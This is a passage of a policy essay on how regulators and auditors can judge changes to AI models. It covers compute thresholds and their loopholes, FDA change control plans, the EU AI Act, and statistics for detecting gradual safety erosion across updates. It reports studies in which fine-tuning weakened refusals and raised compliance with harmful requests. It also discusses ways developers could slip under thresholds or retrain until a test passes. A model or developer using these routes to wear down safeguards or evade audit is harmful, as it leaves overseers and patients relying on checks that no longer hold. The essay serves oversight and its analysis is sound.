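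Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They warn that frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a modified one. They also note that compute has become less correlated with ability, as developers increasingly improve models by means other than the initial training run. Their argument supports using compute to choose which models regulators should look at, but it does not extend to measuring how much a model has changed from its audited baseline.

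### What compute leaves out

According to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), a modifier can raise the risk from a model by making it more capable or by weakening its safeguards. Compute is at best a guide to capability. Seth and colleagues' small medical fine-tune sharply weakened a model's refusals but hardly changed its exam scores, and a regulator looking for a large training run would have missed it. A more accurate measure of the change's size would not have helped much either, because random changes of equal size did no detectable damage in Nikkumbh and colleagues' experiment.

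Lowering the threshold would not solve this problem, though there is a reasoned proposal for a lower one. Pistillo and Villalobos looked for the smallest increase in compute that detectably improves a model. They used a *scaling law*, a formula fitted to earlier training runs, in which a model's prediction error falls in proportion to *C* to the power −0.15. An improvement of 2 per cent, enough to stand out from chance variation, then requires

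0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4 per cent more compute, which they round up to 15. They proposed the figure for an American executive order, since revoked, as the point at which fine-tuning should count towards a model's total. By the same formula, a third more compute lowers the error by about 4.2 per cent. The Commission gives no calculation for its own figure, only its expectation that a modification of that size will cause a significant change.

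Even 15 per cent is far more compute than some improvements need. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that greatly improved a model's performance on several tasks using 0.1 to 1 per cent of the original training compute. The health-software firm would still have to train on more than two trillion tokens to reach 15 per cent.

Other changes use no training compute. When the hospital connects its drug protocols, *C*ₘ is zero, although even safe documents can make a model's answers less safe. Rounding a model's parameters can also be done without training. The guidelines cover models and not the systems around them, so a change of documents is outside their scope. That is a good reason not to use their threshold for an audit of the whole system.

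Merging is harder to classify because it takes little compute itself, but the merged-in weights may come from a very large training run. The Commission counts that earlier training when it works out whether a merged model has systemic risk, but does not explain whether it is also compute "used for the modification". If a company merges two models that took the same amount of compute to train, *C*ₘ is either close to zero or as large as *C*₀, depending on whether the earlier training counts.

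### Loopholes

A company that wants to stay below a threshold can use several methods to get more ability from less training. One is *distillation*, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In one set of experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos describe, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute. Suppose the health-software firm wanted an improvement that would normally take 2.4 × 10²³ operations, a third of the original training compute. With that saving, it would need 9.6 × 10²² operations, or 13 per cent of the original, and would still count only as a modifier.

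The Commission excludes the compute used to train the stronger model. When it assesses systemic risk, it counts the compute used to generate artificial training data, including examples the company discards. But it excludes this compute if the data are publicly accessible, because they are hard to distinguish from other public data. A company could therefore lower its total by publishing the data, without changing the model.

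Pistillo and Villalobos also describe *model expansion*, in which a developer enlarges an existing model instead of training a bigger one from scratch, saving 20 to 76 per cent of the compute. A developer can also let a model calculate for longer each time it answers. Using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can usually replace about 99 per cent of the training compute. A company can make this change after an audit without altering the model's parameters, so it would not trigger any rule based on training.

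They propose adjusting the count, for instance by allowing for a saving of up to tenfold when a developer reuses another model. They concede that the estimates come from experiments not designed to measure such savings. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, suggest the simpler rule of presuming that a model distilled from one above a threshold has inherited that model's capabilities, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

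Thresholds also go out of date. CERRE (2025) expects distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models to make compute a poor proxy for risk. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. If the Commission does raise the threshold, the fallback figure for modifiers will also rise, and a fine-tune that now counts as a new model might no longer do so.

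### Other ways to measure a change

The alternatives differ in what they detect and in when anyone can know the result. The table compares them with compute.

| Measure | Known before the change? | Detects weakened refusals? | Covers new documents or tools? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | No | No |
| Type of training data | Yes | Only as a warning | No |
| Capability gain | No | No | Yes, if the tests use the whole system |
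| Compute-equivalent gain | Only as an estimate from earlier experiments | No | Yes |
| Behavioural difference | No | Yes, if the tests include unsafe requests | Yes, if the tests use the whole system |
| Hybrid legal test | In part | If someone foresees the problem | Yes, in principle |

A rule based on the **type of data** would be the easiest to apply beforehand, because the modifier already has the data. It works best for identifying changes that need an assessment. Hacker and Holweg imagine a company that fine-tunes an advanced model on hate speech from the website 4chan, and the need for a safety assessment there is clear without an experiment. Harmless-looking data isn't enough to justify an exemption, because the same data can leave one model's refusals intact and severely weaken another's.

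**Capability gain** is closer to what the Commission's thresholds are meant to represent. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, another study for the JRC, propose scoring the original and modified models in four broad areas of ability and adding up the differences:

*d* = |*a*₁ − *b*₁| + |*a*₂ − *b*₂| + |*a*₃ − *b*₃| + |*a*₄ − *b*₄|

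If the original model scores 60, 55, 70 and 40 in four areas and the modified model scores 63, 55, 68 and 50, the distance is 3 + 0 + 2 + 10 = 15. The researchers also considered using only the largest difference, here 10, but preferred the sum because it includes every area. The modified model would count as new if the distance exceeded a chosen threshold.

No one can calculate this distance until the modified model exists. It could also be close to zero for a model that has lost its refusals, since the model has the same knowledge as before and only refuses less. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest measuring a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, but leave this for later work.

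**Compute-equivalent gain** is the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement as a given change. By the scaling law above, a fine-tune that lowers a model's prediction error by 4.2 per cent is worth a third more training compute, even if it used only a thousandth of that extra compute. A regulator could keep a one-third rule and apply it equally to distillation, tools and longer calculation. For a well-studied method, a developer could estimate the gain in advance, though an estimate from one model may not hold for another. For a new method, the developer would have to make the change and measure the result. Like the measure of capability it depends on, compute-equivalent gain does not detect damaged safeguards.

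**Behavioural difference** is the most useful of these for deciding whether an old audit still holds. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a method that compares two models' answers question by question and corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 1 means that the models always agree, and 0 means no more agreement than two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show. Suppose both versions of a model get 80 of 100 questions right, each question has four possible answers, and the versions choose the same answer 85 times. The expected agreement is

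0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓ ≈ 0.653

so κ = (0.85 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.57. Accuracy is unchanged, but the models differ noticeably. The modified model may, for example, get five questions wrong that the original got right, and five right that the original got wrong. If the questions concern doses, the hospital needs to see the five new errors.

The full method uses the probability each model assigns to every option, and suits multiple-choice questions much better than the free text a ward assistant writes. The result also depends heavily on which questions the tester picks, so Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer broad capability scores for deciding when a general-purpose model is new. But an auditor's baseline concerns particular requirements in a particular setting, so sensitivity to narrow changes in that setting is an advantage.

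Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold for either measure because they regard that as a policy decision, which needs data on how many models each threshold would cover. They doubt that anyone will soon be able to guarantee in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour. They propose a series of experiments to test whether facts known beforehand, such as the amount of data and compute, predict the measured differences. According to the European Commission (2025), their study was one of six that informed the July guidelines, but the Commission chose a compute threshold for the time being. It left open the use of benchmarks in future, at least for deciding whether a model is general-purpose.

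Some changes can be cleared without any test. Pacchiardi and colleagues include among these changes to how a computer stores a model or to the chips that run it, provided the outputs stay identical. Rounding and pruning (removing some of the parameters) don't qualify, because both can alter the outputs.

Hacker and Holweg's hybrid legal test combines a compute threshold with consequence scanning, a structured search for risks that the modification could create or increase. They also draw on Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, an engineering method in which a team lists the ways a product could fail and considers how severe, how frequent and how easy to detect each failure would be. The test therefore takes account of the setting in which the system is used, which compute does not measure. One of their examples is a retrieval system that gives maintenance workers outdated instructions and puts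 them in danger. Retrieval is near the bottom of Hacker and Holweg's scale of customisation, so the example also shows that the depth of a technical change is a poor guide to the harm it could do.

The health-software firm could complete both parts of this test before training. Because the training would use so little compute, the result would depend on the scan. Its staff would probably foresee a wrong dose taken from an old protocol, but they would be less likely to foresee that medical training might weaken the assistant's refusals of requests unrelated to the ward. Hacker and Holweg also want companies to test the base and modified models together. This could reveal such a failure, but only after the firm has made the change.

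## Changes approved in advance

Nobody can measure whether a change weakens safeguards until the change exists, but a provider can decide beforehand what to measure and which results would be good enough. A *planned change* is one that the provider describes, limits and assesses before release, and can then make later without a new assessment.

Approving changes in advance is attractive mainly because the parties argue about what counts as routine before the system is released. After release, the provider has already paid for the update, customers may be waiting for it, and everyone knows how it scored. The provider can then look for a standard the update meets, and its critics can look for one it fails. In Ferrario's emergency-triage case, the provider and the clinicians had not agreed beforehand whether accuracy or explanations mattered more. Before release, neither side knows which future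 update a given limit will block. A regulator also has more influence at that stage, because it can withhold approval until the limits are adequate.

### The FDA's change control plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a detailed version of this idea. Under a law of December 2022, it can authorise a *predetermined change control plan* together with a device. The manufacturer can then make changes that follow the plan without a new application, even if they would normally require one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains the three parts that a plan for an AI device should contain. The current version, which the FDA (2025) issued under the same title that August, keeps all three. The guidance is not binding, but manufacturers have good reason to follow it because the FDA decides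 whether to authorise each plan.

The *description of modifications* lists each change, the reason for it and the performance the manufacturer expects afterwards. The FDA recommends that the description include a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Retraining on new data of the same kind may qualify, and so may accepting images from another make of scanner. The description also covers how often updates will happen, whether software or people will make them, and whether every customer will get the same version. All the changes must keep the device within its intended use.

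The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it to users. The tests need acceptance criteria fixed in advance and data that the developers kept out of training. They must also cover any specification that the change might affect by accident, and compare the new version with both the original and the most recent previous version. If an update misses a criterion, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the update. The manufacturer may test again if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

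The *impact assessment* deals with benefits and risks, and should:

- compare the device with each change made alone to the original device;
- discuss the benefits and risks of each change, including unintended bias;
- explain how the planned tests will keep the device safe and effective;
- discuss how making one change affects another; and
- describe the cumulative impact of making them all.

The last two items matter because changes that are harmless separately can do damage together, as with the fine-tune and the adapter earlier. This also helps explain why the FDA wants few changes. Three optional changes allow 2³ = 8 versions of a device, counting the original, and ten allow 1,024. A manufacturer is unlikely to test them all, so it has to base its argument on the individual changes, their likely interactions and their total effect.

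*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the August version also contains example scenarios. Those in the 2024 text are hypothetical, but they show how literally the FDA reads a plan. In one, a hospital monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity, the share of real emergencies detected, stays within a set margin of the original. A version that meets both conditions can go straight into use. Another version also predicts instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new application before it can offer this ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

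In another scenario, a manufacturer of ventilator software retrains the software exactly as its plan described, but has to change the *reference standard*, the method for deciding the right answer in each test case. This change also requires a new application. A manufacturer that releases a significant change outside its plan without a new application risks seizure of the product or an injunction.

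### Plans in use

Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised plans through all three of its main routes to market. These routes cover devices similar to ones already on sale, new types of device with low or moderate risk, and the highest-risk devices. In August, Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026) reported a recent example, GE HealthCare's MIM Contour, software that outlines organs on scans for radiotherapy.

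A hospital can learn little from the term "self-updating", since plans can cover both automatic updates and those engineers make by hand. The device's public summary should be more useful, because the FDA recommends that it include the planned changes, the test methods and the performance an update must reach, although manufacturers may leave out trade secrets.

Enough devices have plans that the consultancy Innolitics offers a search tool that filters for them. Innolitics' *PCCPs* cites an FDA product code, QVD, that explicitly includes a plan. A company making a device of that type can start from the conditions the FDA set for the first one. Other countries may follow, since RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised a document on how regulators can adopt such plans.

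### The European exemption

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act covers planned changes to high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first conformity assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

A model that engineers retrain by hand every quarter may not "continue to learn" in this sense, because the Act's preamble refers to systems that adapt automatically. The model's provider can probably rely instead on the definition of substantial modification, which exempts changes foreseen in the first assessment.

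Annex IV of the Act, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, requires a detailed description of the planned changes and of the technical means of keeping the system compliant. The Act says much less than the FDA about what that description should contain:

| | FDA plan | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the plan before release | The FDA | The provider or a notified body, depending on the system |
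| Number of changes | Limited, each one specific | No limit |
| Tests | A method and acceptance criteria for each change | No set method or criteria |
| Combined effect | Interactions and cumulative impact | No separate requirement |
| An update that misses a criterion | The manufacturer records the failure and withholds the update | No specific rule |

The first row may matter most, because the provider of a recruitment system normally carries out its own conformity assessment and so can write a plan, approve it and release updates under it before any outsider has read it. The Act's other duties partly make up for this lack of outside review. A provider must manage risks throughout the system's life and have procedures for handling modifications, and an update that leaves the system non-compliant is unlawful whether or not the provider planned it. A European provider could also follow the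 FDA's format voluntarily and show the resulting plan to an authority that questioned an update.

*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes a problem that remains under both regimes even when a change is allowed. After a permitted update, the same patient's data may produce a different answer. A doctor who has learned over months where the old version tends to go wrong may not know that the pattern of errors has changed. Telling users about every update would give them too much detail, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds above which the provider must inform them.

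### A triage model retrained every quarter

Suppose a model sorts emergency patients into urgent and non-urgent. The plan allows the provider to retrain it every quarter on recent records, with the same inputs and for the same purpose. A new version may replace the old one only if, on patients set aside for testing, it

- flags at least 90 per cent of urgent patients overall;
- flags at least 85 per cent of urgent patients in each of three age groups; and
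- wrongly flags at most 30 per cent of non-urgent patients.

Without the last condition, a model that labelled everyone urgent would pass with perfect sensitivity. The table shows two updates.

| Test patients | Requirement | Spring update | Summer update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 urgent, under 65 | At least 85% flagged | 470 (94.0%) | 485 (97.0%) |
| 300 urgent, 65 to 79 | At least 85% flagged | 279 (93.0%) | 285 (95.0%) |
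| 200 urgent, 80 and over | At least 85% flagged | 184 (92.0%) | 166 (83.0%) |
| All 1,000 urgent | At least 90% flagged | 933 (93.3%) | 936 (93.6%) |
| Non-urgent | At most 30% flagged | 25% | 22% |

The spring update passes, and the provider can release it without asking anyone. The summer update finds more urgent patients overall and raises fewer false alarms. But it misses 34 of the 200 oldest urgent patients, compared with 16 for the spring version, so it fails and the hospital keeps the spring version. If the provider thinks 85 per cent is unrealistic for patients over 80, it can apply to change the plan, but it cannot lower the floor for the update it has just tested.

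The plan also has to say how certain a result must be. Flagging 184 of 200 patients gives 95 per cent confidence that the model's true sensitivity in that group is above about 88 per cent. If the test had included only 40 patients over 80 and the model had flagged 36, the measured sensitivity would be 90 per cent, but the lower limit would be only about 79 per cent. A provider could therefore pass a floor of 85 per cent with a model whose true sensitivity is below it. Applying the floor to the lower limit instead of the measured figure makes this much less likely, but requires more data on small groups.

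### Why one good run is weak evidence

A regulator might approve the quarterly plan after the provider retrains the model once and the new version passes every test. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) show in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* why a single success is weak evidence about the next attempt. They use the term *model recipe* for everything except chance that determines the outcome of training, including the original model, the data, the training settings and the software. Each run of a recipe produces a different model because chance affects, for example, the order of the examples and the starting values of any new parameters.

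Choi and colleagues fine-tuned nine language models to detect false answers to questions. They used four amounts of training data, which made 36 recipes, and ran each recipe 59 times, for 2,124 runs in all. A run failed if its model scored below 0.70 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. In one recipe, the average score was 0.884 and most runs reached about 0.97, but 12 of the 59 runs failed, several of them near the level of guessing. A regulator who saw one run of this recipe would have had about an 80 per cent chance of seeing a success. If the triage model's recipe failed as often, the chance that at least one of four quarterly updates would fail at the first attempt would be

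1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59 per cent

Averages over many runs can mislead as well. Of the 27 recipes whose average cleared 0.70, 15 failed in more than one run in ten. Choi and colleagues therefore propose a *recipe card*, a document that reports how many runs the developer made, how many failed, and the highest failure rate consistent with those counts. If a recipe's true failure rate is ε, the chance of seeing no failure in *N* independent runs is (1 − ε)ᴺ. To keep that chance at or below δ, the developer needs

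*N* ≥ log δ / log(1 − ε)

If ε and δ are both 10 per cent, at least 22 runs are needed. If both are 5 per cent, the minimum is 59, and if both are 1 per cent, it is 459. These minimums apply only if no run fails. One recipe failed in 3 of 59 runs, or about 5 per cent, but the data were still consistent with a failure rate of 11 per cent, so they did not prove that the rate was at most 10 per cent.

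The quarterly plan is still workable despite these results, because the provider has to test every new version before release and would catch a run as bad as the worst ones. But the results do affect how the provider may respond to a failure, because it could keep retraining with different random seeds until a version passes. If each version from an inadequate recipe had an independent 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, ten attempts would give about a 40 per cent chance of at least one pass. The FDA asks how manufacturers will prevent bias when they reuse test data, but it sets no limit on the number of training runs. A plan should set a limit, require a record of the discarded runs, and reserve some test data to check the version that finally passes.

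Each quarter's retraining is also a new recipe because it uses new patients' records. One of Choi and colleagues' recipes never failed in 59 runs on question-answering data, but the same procedure failed in 20 of 29 runs on dialogue and 5 of 29 on summaries. Adding three months of records from the same hospital would normally be a much smaller change than switching from question answering to dialogue or summaries. The result is more relevant to a plan that lets the provider retrain the model separately at each hospital, since patients and record-keeping may differ a great deal between hospitals.

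The experiments measured accuracy on one family of tasks, in models with at most 14 billion parameters. Fraser and colleagues found that safety similarly depends on the seed, though their runs varied by several points and did not collapse. The 59 runs took under seven minutes for the smallest model and about 2.6 hours for the largest. For a very large model, even 22 runs could cost more than a new audit.

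### A plan that covers everything

A provider could write that it may "modify the model to maintain or improve performance". Nearly any update would fit that description, so the provider would get an exemption without doing the assessment that should justify it. One way to check a plan is to ask the provider for a plausible update that the plan would block. The triage plan blocks the summer version, but a plan with the wording above blocks nothing because it does not define performance.

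The FDA guards against this by linking each change to its own test, and it accepts that more comprehensive testing can support a wider range of changes. It also reads the listed changes narrowly. In another of its scenarios, a company's software checks X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes, and the company trains it on the same images to also find collapsed lungs. The new function is just as accurate as the old one, but the company still needs a new application because the plan did not mention that function.

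A plan with a short list of changes can still be too permissive if its criteria are lax. Choi and colleagues compared three recipes at several pass marks. All three looked acceptable at 0.50, the level of guessing, but only one did at 0.70. The triage plan would also be too permissive with a floor of 50 per cent, however precisely it described the retraining.

In Europe, an authority could object that a vague plan lacks the detailed description Annex IV requires and so does not qualify for the exemption. But if the provider did its own assessment, the objection would probably come only after the update was in use, and planning was supposed to prevent such late disputes.

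### Failures that nobody can list

Acceptance criteria suit the triage model because it gives each patient one of two labels, and doctors can later establish which label was right. The hospital's ward assistant writes free text, which can be wrong in far more ways. The FDA asks manufacturers to check specifications that a change might affect, but they can only check specifications that someone has written down. For example, a firm would have no obvious reason to test languages missing from its training data, though Nikkumbh and colleagues found signs of damage in those languages too.

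Regulators have not settled how to handle such systems. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before release and monitor them afterwards. The paper grades a device by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce broadly supports this approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). American and British officials were still discussing rules better suited to these products in October, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

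The health-software firm could still plan some changes if it limited what could change instead of trying to predict every failure. A plan might let the hospital replace a drug protocol with a newer one for the same drug, in the same format, after a pharmacist has approved it. Each replacement would have to pass a fixed set of dose questions and a repeat of the general safety tests.

Clinicians could also read a random sample of answers, which can reveal faults that no one thought to test for. But a fault that affects one answer in 10,000 has only about a 3 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of 300.

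Replacing the assistant's underlying model is much less suited to a plan. The new model may differ from the old one in any respect, so the firm cannot put a useful limit on the change. The tests needed to make up for that would amount to a full audit.

### Changes by someone outside the plan

An FDA plan covers changes that the manufacturer makes under its own quality system. It can include local versions if the manufacturer explains which site conditions would justify one. In the ventilator example, the manufacturer retrains the software for particular hospitals. If a hospital's own engineers retrained it, even by the same method, they would be working outside that quality system, and the manufacturer's authorisation would give no assurance about the result.

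The AI Act is less clear. Article 43(4) requires the provider to have determined the change in advance, but does not say that the provider must make it. A hospital that replaced its drug protocols exactly as the health-software firm's plan described could reasonably argue that the change was foreseen. It would need to know the plan's terms, run the required tests and keep the results. The Act requires the instructions for use to include any pre-determined changes, so the hospital should at least learn that the plan exists. If its IT staff replaced the files without running the tests, they would have made a different change from the one the firm assessed.

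The adapter vendor has a weaker case because it took no part in the firm's plan. The firm could include future adapter versions as planned changes, but only if it received each version before release and tested it with its own fine-tuned parameters.

If the firm rents the underlying model through an API, the original developer could also disrupt the plan by replacing the model without knowing about the firm's acceptance criteria. The firm would need a contract that let it keep using the old version until the new one had been shown to meet those criteria.

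## Many small changes added together

A provider may consider an update acceptable to release because it reduces the system's safety only slightly, and may release later updates for the same reason. No single change is large enough to require a new audit, but together the changes may make the system much less safe than the version the auditors tested.

Whether anyone notices depends largely on which earlier version the testers use for comparison:

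- Under a *previous-version rule*, they compare each new version with the one it replaces.
- Under a *baseline rule*, they compare it with the audited baseline, however many versions have come in between.

If a model gave safe answers to 95 per cent of test prompts at its audit, and each of five later updates lowered that share by 1.5 percentage points, the share would fall to 87.5 per cent.

| Version | Safe answers | Change from previous version | Change from audited baseline |
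|---|---|---|---|
| Audited | 95.0% | | |
| Update 1 | 93.5% | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Update 2 | 92.0% | −1.5 | −3.0 |
| Update 3 | 90.5% | −1.5 | −4.5 |
| Update 4 | 89.0% | −1.5 | −6.0 |
| Update 5 | 87.5% | −1.5 | −7.5 |

After five updates, unsafe answers have risen from 5 to 12.5 per cent. If the provider tolerates an increase of up to 2 percentage points, a rule that compares each update with the previous version allows all five and would allow a sixth. A rule that compares each update with the baseline stops the process at the second update.

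Companies in a supply chain can easily end up comparing each new version only with the previous one, because each company may have only the version it received. In the hospital example, the pharmacy can compare its new drug protocols with the old ones, but it has never seen the model that the original developer audited.

### What 500 prompts can detect

The table gives the model's true rates, which testers can only estimate. Suppose they give each version 500 new prompts, drawn independently. If two versions both had a true rate of 95 per cent, the standard error of the difference between their scores (its typical size from chance alone) would be

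√(2 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 500) ≈ 1.38 percentage points

By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, here about 2.7 points. A true drop of 1.5 points is smaller than this, so the testers have only about a one-in-six chance of detecting the first one, and a smaller chance of detecting each later one. Comparing update 5 directly with the audited version would detect the total drop of 7.5 points about 99 per cent of the time.

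A larger test would be more likely to detect the first drop, but the testers would need about 3,800 prompts per version for an 80 per cent chance of doing so. Even if they could measure every drop perfectly, each update would still pass the previous-version rule, because each drop is 1.5 points and the rule allows 2.

**Reusing the same prompts** is often cheaper than adding more. Most prompts get the same result from both versions, so only those whose result flips tell the testers anything about the difference. Suppose an update turns 9 safe answers unsafe and 1 unsafe answer safe, a net loss of 8 prompts out of 500, or 1.6 points. If flips in either direction were equally likely, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 9 to 1 would be

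2 × (1 + 10) / 2¹⁰ ≈ 2 per cent

The drop is therefore statistically significant, although a test with new prompts would probably have missed it. Reusing the same prompts has this advantage only when few answers flip between safe and unsafe. If 20 answers became unsafe and 12 became safe, the net loss would be the same, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 22 per cent of the time.

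*RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, proposes measuring the flips directly:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *g*ₜ(*x*) is the type of outcome that version *t* gives for request *x*, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. If the testers count safe and unsafe answers as the outcomes, *D* is 2 per cent in the 9-to-1 case and 6.4 per cent in the 20-to-12 case. Someone should inspect the requests whose outcomes flipped, but a high value is not in itself a failure, since some flips may be improvements. *D* would not count a changed dose if both versions answered the question, so *RADE* pairs it with a check of whether answers are correct.

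The framework compares consecutive versions, but a tester can also calculate an upper limit on the total change since the audit by adding up the *D* values. If a prompt's outcome differs between the audited version and update 5, it must have flipped in at least one of the five updates. Five updates with a *D* of 2 per cent each can therefore leave at most 10 per cent of the test prompts with a different outcome from the audited version. A firm that no longer has access to the audited model could still keep this running total, though the limit applies only to the prompts in its test set.

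Reusing prompts also shows which answers got worse after an update, which is hard to predict. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined five updates within model families and found no single signal, such as the new model's confidence, that reliably predicted which answers would get worse. But developers may gradually adjust the model to suit the familiar prompts, so *RADE* recommends testing every update on a new set of prompts as well as a permanent one.

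**Frequent testing produces false alarms.** At the 5 per cent level, a test reports a difference that doesn't exist one time in 20. With 20 independent tests and no real change, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

A provider could correct for this by testing each update at the 0.25 per cent level, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to about 5 per cent. But with 500 new prompts per version, a difference would have to exceed about 4.2 points instead of 2.7 to count as significant, so small drops would be even harder to find. More refined corrections exist, but *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that they guarantee the error rate only if the data come from the same distribution throughout, which is not the case in a hospital, where patients and questions change with the season.

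### Simulated approvals

Statisticians who work on drug trials call gradual decline of this kind *bio-creep*. If each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one approved, a series of successful trials can end with a drug much worse than the first.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for diagnostic software. A manufacturer kept proposing new versions, and an automatic rule decided whether to approve them. To pass, a version had to be better on sensitivity or specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears) and at most 5 points worse on the other.

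In one simulation, each proposal made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating which measure got worse. Any two consecutive proposals, if approved, therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points. Both fell from about 79 to 72 per cent over roughly nine approved changes under the previous-version rule, but ended at about 78 per cent under the baseline rule.

The baseline rule did worse when the software had improved since its first approval. In another simulation, the original version scored about 70 per cent, and later proposals improved for a time, then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Because the rule still compared each proposal with the original, it approved changes that made the improved software worse. Both measures ended at 75 per cent, compared with 80 per cent under the previous-version rule.

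Feng and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each proposal with every version approved so far and limiting the expected number of bad approvals. Under this stricter rule, the software ended at about 78 per cent in the first case and 80 in the second. But it improved more slowly when every proposal was a large improvement, with average performance over the whole period of 75 per cent, compared with 77 under the previous-version rule.

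These simulations used a stable patient population and invented proposals, so the size of the effects means little for a real system, but the reasoning still applies. For safety, falling below the audited baseline is worse than slipping back towards it, because the auditors accepted the baseline. But staff on a ward may have come to rely on a better version, and they would want to know if performance dropped. A provider therefore needs to compare each new version with both the audited baseline and the version it replaces, as the FDA recommends for change control plans, and treat the baseline as the minimum.

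### Successive fine-tuning

In several 2026 experiments, researchers fine-tuned the same model repeatedly, as a series of modifiers might. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, adapted Llama-2-7B-Chat to five subjects in turn, with 5,000 examples for each. After each subject, they calculated a safety score from the model's refusals, truthfulness and freedom from bias. The table gives averages over five seeds for ordinary fine-tuning and for their protective method.

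| After training on | Ordinary fine-tuning | SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 89.8 |
| Law | 61.5 | 87.1 |
| Code | 43.6 | 85.2 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 83.4 |
| Science | 24.9 | 81.6 |

The model lost between 7.8 and 17.9 points at each step of ordinary fine-tuning, so a tester using either comparison rule should have noticed the drop. The losses got smaller towards the end, but Guo and colleagues attribute this to the model having few refusals left to lose.

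SafeAnchor steers training away from the directions in parameter space that matter most for safe answers. After each subject, it also compares the model's refusal rate with the original model's and adds safety training if the rate has fallen by more than 5 per cent. The results are much better, but they also resemble the worked example more closely, since no step reduced the score by more than 2.7 points but the five together reduced it by 9.8. The check covers only refusals, so a model could become less truthful or more biased without triggering the extra training.

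Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, examined whether the order of changes matters. They fine-tuned two models on computer code, summaries in German and science questions, in all six possible orders, and measured how many of 240 harmful requests each model fulfilled. The share fulfilled rose for both models in every order, on average from 5.8 to 33.5 per cent for Llama-3-8B and from 52.1 to 68.7 per cent for Mistral-7B.

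The rate did not rise at every step, and one of the Mistral runs shows that the two comparison rules can give opposite results. After training on science and then summaries, the model fulfilled 72.9 per cent of the harmful requests. Further training on code lowered this to 57.9 per cent. A tester using the previous-version rule would report a 15-point improvement, while one using the baseline rule would report that the model was 5.8 points worse than the original.

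The damage an update did also depended on when it was applied. Training on science questions raised Llama's rate by 4.6 points when it came first, but by 12.9 or 21.7 points when it came last. A tester also could not find the total by trying each update separately on the original model. Alone, the three updates raised the rate by 24.6, 22.9 and 4.6 points, which would add up to a final rate of 57.9 per cent, but the measured rates after all three ranged from 19.6 to 52.1 per cent.

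Guo and colleagues found much less variation. Ordinary fine-tuning on medicine, law and code lowered the safety score to between 40.5 and 44.9 in all six orders. The two teams used different subjects and measures, which may explain the disagreement. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ran most orders with only one seed. When they repeated one order with three seeds, the final rates varied by a few points, so chance probably does not explain all of the variation they found between orders.

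Their data also allow a rough test of whether dividing a change into smaller ones makes it safer. A single fine-tune on 5,000 code examples raised the harmful rate by 24.6 points for Llama and 7.1 for Mistral. When they divided 5,000 code examples among three successive fine-tunes, the total rise was 22.9 points for Llama and 17.5 for Mistral. Splitting the change did not prevent the damage in either model. The Mistral figures do not prove that splitting makes matters worse, because these are single runs and the division may have altered the training schedule.

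*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers one possible reason why a late update does more harm. The paper tracks a model's parameters during a single fine-tuning run on harmless data and measures how far they move in a "danger" direction, found by training a copy of the model on harmful data. For Qwen3-8B, most of the movement came early, while a safety score fell only from about 5.0 to 4.0. The movement then slowed, but the score dropped to below 1.0. If successive updates behave like the stages of one run, several nearly harmless updates could bring a model close to the point where the next small one does serious damage.

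*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for more optimism. It draws on earlier work that describes a "safety basin", a region of parameter settings within which a model stays safe and outside which its safety collapses. Many small changes might keep a model inside the basin, even though one large change can push it out.

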